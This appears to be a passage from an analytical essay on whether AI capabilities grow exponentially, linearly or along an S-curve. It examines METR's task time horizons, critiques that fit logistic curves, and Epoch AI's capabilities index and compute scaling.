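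Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution about the speed-up. He re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed the easier range between late 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from measuring progress on a logarithmic scale of human time. This can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, when the horizon was already well past that range and rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling roughly every three and a half months.

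The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 isn't strictly comparable with the January table, because METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. A penalty on steep slopes had made every model's curve too shallow, which shortened the 50% horizons of weak models, lengthened those of strong ones, and so slightly exaggerated the growth. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and put Opus 4.6's at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

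When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The chart can therefore support only a lower bound of 16 hours for that model.

These differences in doubling time greatly change the forecasts. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and forecast that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.8 doublings short of one month. A model would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days.

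### A year's growth against the forecasts

Opus 4.6 came out a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-5 halfway between them, which makes it a convenient test of simple forecasts.

| Forecast for February 2026 | Predicted horizon | Opus 4.6's horizon compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour 29 minutes | 8 times as long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling every seven months | 3 hours 17 minutes | 3.7 times as long |
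| Straight line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 6 hours 8 minutes | Twice as long |
| Exponential through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 | 12 hours 43 minutes | 6% shorter |

In early 2025, the obvious forecast was that the length of tasks AI can complete would keep doubling every seven months. This forecast was less accurate than a straight line through two recent models, because the line included GPT-5's result, which already reflected some of the faster growth. A straight line drawn in February 2025, through GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would have been much too low. Exponential growth was therefore a better assumption than linear growth in early 2025, but an accurate forecast also needed the right doubling time.

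The success of the last forecast is less impressive than it looks. The three horizons, at half-year intervals, are 60, 214 and 719 minutes. The ratios between them are 3.6 and 3.4, nearly equal, as they should be if growth is exponential. But if the March correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the ratios would be 2.9 and 4.2, and growth would look superexponential. If only the tasks METR has kept private are counted, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The second ratio is then about 2.0, and growth would seem to have slowed. Three models are too few to show whether growth is exponential, and the case that it is rests mainly on the eleven or so doublings before them.

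### What a twelve-hour horizon rests on

Opus 4.6's horizon is hard to measure precisely because METR has so few tasks near it. Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human times; the rest had estimates, and none was longer than 30 hours. If the horizon had kept growing by a factor of 3.4 every half-year, it would have reached about 40 hours by August 2026, longer than any task METR had. In early April, five weeks before METR posted its 16-hour notice, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

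Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can move the result by hours. Removing the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always passed one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never passed. On two others, the pass rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. A model could have seen the answers to public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine, because Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at this kind of optimisation problem.

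Easy tasks can also distort the horizon. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial, and those failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. With the failures removed, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, because the curve stayed high for longer tasks before dropping more steeply.

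The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks rated longest are likely to be ones whose lengths were overestimated by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might reduce those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

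Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time, because many of them shift every model's horizon together. If people needed twice as long for every task, every horizon would double and the trend line would shift upwards without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

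ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger programmers attempted the harder tasks, which might change the slope. If they did, long tasks would have looked shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR would have underestimated the growth. The choice of tasks is a more immediate concern, because the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth when METR switched to a new set of tasks.

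Kwa and colleagues argue that even if the horizons are wrong by a factor of ten, the long-run forecast would not change much. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which is a delay of about two years at the seven-month pace and ten months at the 89-day pace. Their argument holds only if the error factor stays the same as tasks get longer.

### Half the time or four times in five

Few employers would accept someone who failed at half of their work, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon. It follows from the same curve:

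80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

When β is 1, as in the example above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter but doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. On that evidence, requiring higher reliability delays when models reach a given horizon but doesn't change the shape of the growth. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings, which take about 16 months at the 2025 paper's pace.

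An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are all close to its 50% horizon. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours for a GPT-5 agent whose horizon it estimated at the time as 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the agent reliably completes can therefore get a success rate well above 50% on those tasks.

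Some jobs need a success rate far above 80%. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects a similar trend at high reliability, but models' failures on trivial tasks show that the fitted curve is least trustworthy at that level.

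### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR timed were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this unfamiliarity on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12 hours of work for a newcomer would take someone who knew the project between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

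They also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas including self-driving and computer use. METR summarizes the findings as similar exponential trends with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

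The pace varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real open-source software projects, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect part of the difference comes from the human completion times, which may be too short for the easier problems.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the trend doesn't hold for real work. Using data from OpenAI and Google, he says that the tasks AI can handle inside those companies are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. He finds that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts.

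OpenAI's own figures support him on the size of the gap. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both rates are still below 50%, though METR's best horizon passed 16 hours the same year.

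The evidence on growth is more mixed. Applying METR's formula to those two pairs of percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours by the autumn, a doubling every five or six months. That is slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its original one. The 80% horizon hardly grows, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in the autumn. These are rough estimates, since each curve has only two points and all but the autumn 50% horizon lie outside the range of the data. But they show how Naam could find little progress at 80% while success on longer tasks was rising quickly. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the progress.

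METR has since started to measure messier work itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is a new assessment of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR would need results on the same tasks from several generations of models to find out whether judgement is improving exponentially from a lower starting point or hardly improving at all.

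## The case for an S-curve

METR's eleven or so doublings could also be the lower half of an S-curve. People who expect AI progress to level off usually argue that no physical process grows exponentially forever and that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so present data can't rule out a plateau in the near future.

The first step is true of the inputs to AI development, such as chips, electricity and money. It applies less directly to the time horizon, which is measured in human working time. A system that completed tasks of every length at least half the time would have an infinite horizon without breaking any physical law. Horizons would plateau only if inputs ran short or methods stopped working on longer tasks.

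The second step follows from the formula for a logistic curve with ceiling γ, early growth rate r and inflection point t₀:

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and h is close to the exponential γe^(r(t − t₀)). When the S-curve has reached a share s of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − s). At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 11% higher, and at the inflection point, where s is one half, it is twice as high. METR (2026) puts the usual error in a model's horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. A model released at the inflection point could therefore still appear to be on the exponential, and it would take several models in a row to show the bend.

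Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested the third step by fitting four curves to METR's task results: an exponential, two that can grow faster than an exponential, and one with a ceiling on ability. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart. The exponential reached a horizon of 125 years, a possible threshold for fully automated programming, in mid-2032 on average. The two faster curves reached it in December 2029 and June 2030, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reached even a one-month horizon.

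Moss's result supports the conclusion that a plateau is possible, but it doesn't make one likely. The same data also don't rule out acceleration, and when he fitted a curve that could bend either way, the fitted curve grew faster than exponentially.

### An inflection point in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) go further and claim that the data don't support exponential growth. The three University of Pennsylvania researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they released their preprint. METR had reported that logistic fits put the inflection point far in the future.

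They compared five curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between predicted and measured horizons.

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 |
| Two logistic curves, for base and reasoning ability | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 |
| Two exponentials | 2,875 |

The square roots of 27 and 340 are about 5 and 18, so the logistic curve typically missed by around 5 minutes and METR's exponential by around 18. The S-curve's apparent advantage depends on measuring errors in minutes. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, which measures each error by the ratio between the predicted and actual horizons.

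| Model | Measured horizon | Invented prediction | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | 0.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 117 minutes | 400 | 0.02 |

When a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes, a prediction for GPT-2 that is 15 times too long adds almost nothing to the error the fit minimizes, while a 15% miss on GPT-5 adds about 1,800 times as much. The fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models. Their horizons had risen by roughly similar amounts, so the nearly straight middle of an S-curve fits them well. When a curve is fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, every model from 2019 onwards counts, and the curve has to match the long run of doublings.

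The better choice depends on the question. Errors in minutes or hours may matter to someone planning for next year's models. But whether growth is exponential is a question about ratios, and a fit that is nearly the same whether GPT-2's horizon was 2 seconds or 30 can provide little information about them.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their comparison with METR "not rigorous" because their two-part model has more parameters, and they list the different ways of fitting the curves as a limitation. Like METR, they scored every curve on the same data used to fit it, because 15 models are too few to hold some back. They also chose the single logistic curve's parameters to minimise the error reported in the table, which gave that curve a further advantage.

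The last row of the table shows that the errors are weak evidence about the curve's shape. A model made of two exponentials can come as close as one likes to a single exponential if its second part shrinks towards zero, so it could not have had a larger error if the researchers had fitted both models to minimise the error in minutes. Its error was more than eight times as large because they fitted it to passes and failures on individual tasks instead.

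A plain logistic curve is also hard to reconcile with the speed-up since 2024. Its growth rate is r(1 − h/γ), which falls from the beginning, so each doubling takes longer than the one before, whereas METR's doubling times have become shorter. Korenblit, commenting on Moss's analysis, fitted a trend with a break and found the break in early 2024, with a much steeper slope afterwards, though the fit was only slightly better than a single line's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

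### The ceiling and the next three models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling here is twice the horizon on the inflection date in June 2025. Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but METR's figures for models released around then give a good estimate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons at the launch of GPT-5: 92 minutes for o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours. Using METR's other published figure for o3, 110 minutes, would raise the ceiling only to about 220 minutes.

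METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. For models measured on the new tasks, the table uses a ceiling raised by the same proportion, an adjustment that favors the S-curve.

| Model | METR's tasks | 50% time horizon | Estimated ceiling | Horizon as a multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4 hours 49 minutes | 3 hours 25 minutes | 1.4 |
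| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New | At least 16 hours | 5 hours 20 minutes | At least 3 |

METR had published the Opus 4.5 figure before the preprint appeared, but the model isn't among the preprint's 15. Including it wouldn't have settled much, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January note said its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The lower value is almost exactly the estimated ceiling.

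The later models are much harder to reconcile with it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so even the low end is level with the raised ceiling of about five hours. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had extrapolated an exponential to predict a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative. A forecast that horizons would level off at about five hours was too low by a far wider margin.

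This refutes one ceiling, not every S-curve. Anyone can refit a logistic curve to include Opus 4.6, get a later inflection point and a higher ceiling, and do the same after the next model. But a prediction that changes with each release isn't much use for planning. Moss's curve with a ceiling below one month hasn't been refuted so far, since no model has a measured horizon near that length.

Ge and colleagues later presented their argument at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the more definite title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. In the abstract, they repeat that the inflection point "has already passed" and add a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The abstract doesn't mention Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview.

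### Two technologies multiplied together

The second model in the preprint is more interesting, because it gives a reason for the shape of the curve. It treats a language model's base ability and its trained reasoning as separate technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base and reasoning each follow a separate logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Ge and colleagues multiply the two because reasoning adds little without a strong base model but greatly improves one. They argue that gains from more data and larger models were running out just as reasoning arrived, and that reasoning kept the total rising.

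They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after the first reasoning model, and that reasoning would reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The second date is more than six months after the newest model in their data, so it is much less certain than its precision suggests.

The model's projection diverges from METR's exponential only after early July 2026. If the model is right about the curve's shape, horizons should have doubled more slowly in models released since then. A clean test would run models from before and after July on the same tasks, including many that take people well over 16 hours. The evidence published since falls short of that test. Newsroom America reported continued exponential growth from METR's November update, which counts against a general plateau, though perhaps not against one on tasks that need judgement.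 The success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* come from only two dates, March and October, so they can't show whether growth slowed after July. Naam's comparison, from June to October, fits the test best, and his finding of slow growth is the most favourable to Ge and colleagues. But it concerns an 80% success rate on a company's changing internal work, whereas their model predicts 50% horizons on METR's fixed tasks.

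If the model's projection stayed close to METR's trend until July, it was also already too low in February, when Opus 4.6's horizon was nearly four times what seven-month doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give. Growth could still slow as the model projected, but from a higher level.

### How S-curves add up to an exponential

Multiplying S-curves can also produce growth that looks exponential for a long time. Suppose three new techniques arrive two years apart, and each multiplies the length of tasks AI can complete by four over the two years after it arrives, then adds no further gains. Each technique contributes a factor that rises from 1 to 4 along an S-curve.

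| Year | First technique | Second technique | Third technique | Product | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 40 | 32 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 256 |

The product keeps doubling at a nearly steady rate for six years, although no single technique grows for more than two. If each technique multiplies the total by M and a new one arrives every T years, the long-run growth rate is ln M / T. An analyst in year 2 or year 4 would correctly see that the current technique had levelled off but would be wrong to predict a plateau, while the same prediction in year 6 would be right. The product's growth up to that point looks the same in all three cases, so the forecast depends on knowing which techniques are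 coming.

Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They drop the "1 +" from their formula, so the theorem describes a different situation, in which all k technologies grow from the start. Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each technology that levels off then lowers the growth rate by about one, so doublings only get slower until the last technology levels off and growth stops. With the "1 +", a technology leaves the product unchanged until it arrives, so a late arrival such as reasoning can speed growth up again.

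They interpret METR's forecast as a bet that breakthroughs will continue, which is reasonable given the past decade but not guaranteed. In aviation, breakthroughs continued for a time and then stopped. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic reason or regulatory support to build a successor, so the record still stands.

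### When, rather than whether

Alexander's main reply to the S-curve argument is that people can know that a trend will bend without knowing when. He lists forecasts that predicted the bend too early. The UN repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued. He gives first place among these mistakes to Ge and colleagues, because the next model released was far above their curve.

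He is a little unfair to them, since they wrote that they didn't aim to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. He also collected only plateau forecasts that failed, so his examples can't show how often such forecasts fail. An enthusiast who had extrapolated the airspeed record beyond ramjets would have made the opposite mistake, predicting growth that didn't happen.

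Alexander proposes Lindy's Law for trends whose causes nobody understands. It is the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the rule's simplest form, a trend that has run for T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so T is seven years. The trend then has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting another seven.

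The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which for METR's trend appears to be 2024. That would make T two years and raise the chance of another change within the next two years to 50%. But the change needn't be a plateau, since the last one made growth faster.

Forecasters can do better than Lindy's Law if they know what drives the trend. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that horizons would keep growing about tenfold a year only until 2026 or 2027, then probably return to a slower pace (before 2024 it was about threefold). Growth is expected to slow because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, will by then take up a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small budget quickly, but once that budget is a large part of the total, it can't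 grow much faster than the total does. The predicted S-curve is therefore a shift to slower exponential growth, not a standstill.

The slowdown hadn't appeared at Anthropic by October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined benchmark score. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

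### Scores that stop at 100%

The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* uses ordinary benchmarks to argue for an S-curve. It responds to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who used the word "exponential" eight times in one post about AI and included charts of four benchmarks. All four are scored as percentages, so an exponential fitted to any of them must eventually pass 100%. One was GDPval, in which experts compare AI's work with that of professionals. Mollick's curve for it doubled every 237 days and was at 87% on 5 March 2026, so it would have passed 100% around 21 April.

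The essay also finds signs of a poor fit below the ceiling. On GPQA Diamond, the eight latest models all scored below Mollick's exponential. On Humanity's Last Exam, his curve was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in between. Points should scatter on both sides of a good curve. The essay concludes that an S-curve or even a straight line would fit these data better.

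This is a sound objection to Mollick's charts, but it doesn't show that AI is slowing down. Scores on a fixed test would follow an S-curve even if time horizons kept growing exponentially. In METR's formula, exponential growth in the horizon makes the log-odds of success on tasks of a given length rise linearly, so the success rate follows a logistic curve over time. The curve levels off because the models already succeed at nearly all of those tasks.

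The essay's doubt about METR's own chart is harder to answer. Once models make few enough errors that running them longer improves their answers, horizons might grow mainly because people run them for longer. The growth in what AI can complete would still be real, but horizons would keep doubling only while someone was willing to pay for the longer runs. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, a set of logic puzzles, the top-scoring version of GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while a much lower-scoring version of GPT-5.1 cost $0.28.

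## The case for straight lines: capability indices and the cost of each step

The research group Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index from about forty benchmarks. The index has no maximum score, so it can keep rising after models have mastered any one benchmark. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in roughly a straight line, while the computing power companies use to train models has grown exponentially. People who call AI progress linear usually mean that each equal step forward takes several times as much computing power as the last.

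### One scale for forty benchmarks

A model that scores 80% on one test may be weaker than a model that scores 30% on a much harder one. Examiners face the same problem when students sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the students' ability and the exams' difficulty together. It works only if some students take both exams, because their results show how much harder one is than the other. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar approach to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch built its index on that paper's method.

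They predict each score with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the same function as in METR's formula for the time horizon.

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. When they are equal, the bracket is zero and the model should score 50%. The slope α controls how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. A computer adjusts C, D and α for all the models and benchmarks together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

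For example, Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini, run with medium reasoning, an index score of 142. The model got 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Its capability was the same both times, so the formula puts the competition's difficulty below 142 and FrontierMath's above it.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows what the slope does by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. One is WeirdML, in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems, and the other is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles.

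| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 is 0.37, so its predicted score is σ(0.37), or 59%. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.97, which gives 72%. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they need about eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Scores on both benchmarks then follow an S-curve, steeper on ARC-AGI, even though capability rises in a straight line.

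The scores determine only how models compare with each other. Adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling those values and halving the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about release dates or training, so the straight line over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

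A single score can't describe every model well. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on one that tests working out where photographs were taken. Some Google models showed the reverse. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports a similar split in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on the software ones, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167.

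Perfect scores cause a different problem, because the formula reaches 100% only at infinite capability. Epoch treats a perfect score as 99.9%, and Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs 11 more index points to raise its expected score from 99% to 99.9%. The model's scores on other benchmarks dilute the effect, but the effect grows as models get perfect scores on more benchmarks.

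### From 126 to 174

In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and the other by 6.

| Model | Released | Index score | Epoch's line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 131 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
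| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The last two rows are real forecasts, because the newest model Epoch used for the line was Claude Fable 5. Astra scored within a point of the line. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored six points above the line, at the top of the range where Epoch expected 90% of new record-holders to fall.

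The comparison makes the line look slightly worse than it should, because Epoch switched to a new statistical method that autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Astra a revised score of 169. On the revised scores, the record rose by five points in just over two months, about twice the usual pace. But the record has always risen unevenly. It rose by six points in the three months before o1 and by only two in the three months after. Bogaart and colleagues call the new record notable but point out that it is just one data point.

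There is more evidence for the change of pace in 2024. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the date at which the line bends. The result was April 2024, with progress almost twice as fast afterwards. However, when they ran the same procedure on simulated data in which nothing had sped up, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time. A bend found this way is a reason to look more closely, which Epoch did the following spring.

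### Eight curves, tested on the next six months

Epoch AI's April 2026 study compared eight curves on four measures of capability: the index itself, METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and a score based on WeirdML. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about progress |
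|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two lines | A separate line for reasoning models | Constant pace in each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | One line, with at most one change of slope | Constant pace before and after the change |
| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up, but less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Gains the same amount of speed each year |
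| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Pace multiplies by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches infinity on a particular date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early models only, measured how far its predictions missed models released over the next six months (a period chosen in advance), then added one more model and repeated the test. It then removed observations one at a time to see whether a different curve would forecast best, because with so few models a single model can decide the ranking.

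Two lines predicted best overall on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics score. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, with no sign of a change of pace. Epoch suggests that the set-up may explain this, since models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes such a change hard to detect.

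Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any curves, so "linear" means something different for the horizon than for the other three measures. A straight line means that the horizon in minutes grows exponentially. Two lines mean two periods of exponential growth, the second with a shorter doubling time, and the "exponential" in the table would mean superexponential growth. Epoch's study therefore supports METR's finding of exponential growth in task length as much as it supports straight lines on the index.

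The winning curve also relies partly on hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have drawn the second line, because no reasoning model had come out yet. On each of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve affects current forecasts, because two lines imply that progress has been steady since late 2024, while a quadratic implies that it is still getting faster. A few more scores as far above the line as Claude Fable 5.2's would favour the quadratic.

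None of the eight curves levels off, so the study doesn't test for an S-curve. Only the two lines and the broken line could have shown any slowdown.

Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up on work whose quality is harder to check. The three measures on which it did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies can use such tasks for large-scale reinforcement learning, and have tried to improve their models' performance on them.

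### What each step costs

The inputs to AI development have grown in a different way from the scores. The main one is training compute, the total number of calculations that a computer performs to train a model. Ho and colleagues describe its effect on capability with the equation

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to capability.

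They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in capability. The average k was 0.168, which means a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units on their scale. That is about 9 points on the published index, because the models Epoch fixed 20 points apart on the index are 0.84 units apart on that scale. A company that relied on compute alone would need ten times as much to gain 9 points, a hundred times as much to gain 18 and a thousand times as much to gain 27.

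Companies have kept up by multiplying compute every year. If F grows by a factor g each year, ln F rises by ln g, so capability rises in a straight line. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, about 0.30 of it from better algorithms. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to training compute growing by a factor of about 4.5 a year, since 0.25/0.168 is roughly 1.5 and e^1.5 is about 4.5.

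Research on scaling laws describes similar diminishing returns in another form. A scaling law relates compute to a model's prediction error, such as how badly it guesses the next word of a text. Some of this error is unavoidable, because nobody can always guess the next word. The rest is reducible, and it typically falls as a power of compute:

reducible error = A × F^(−s).
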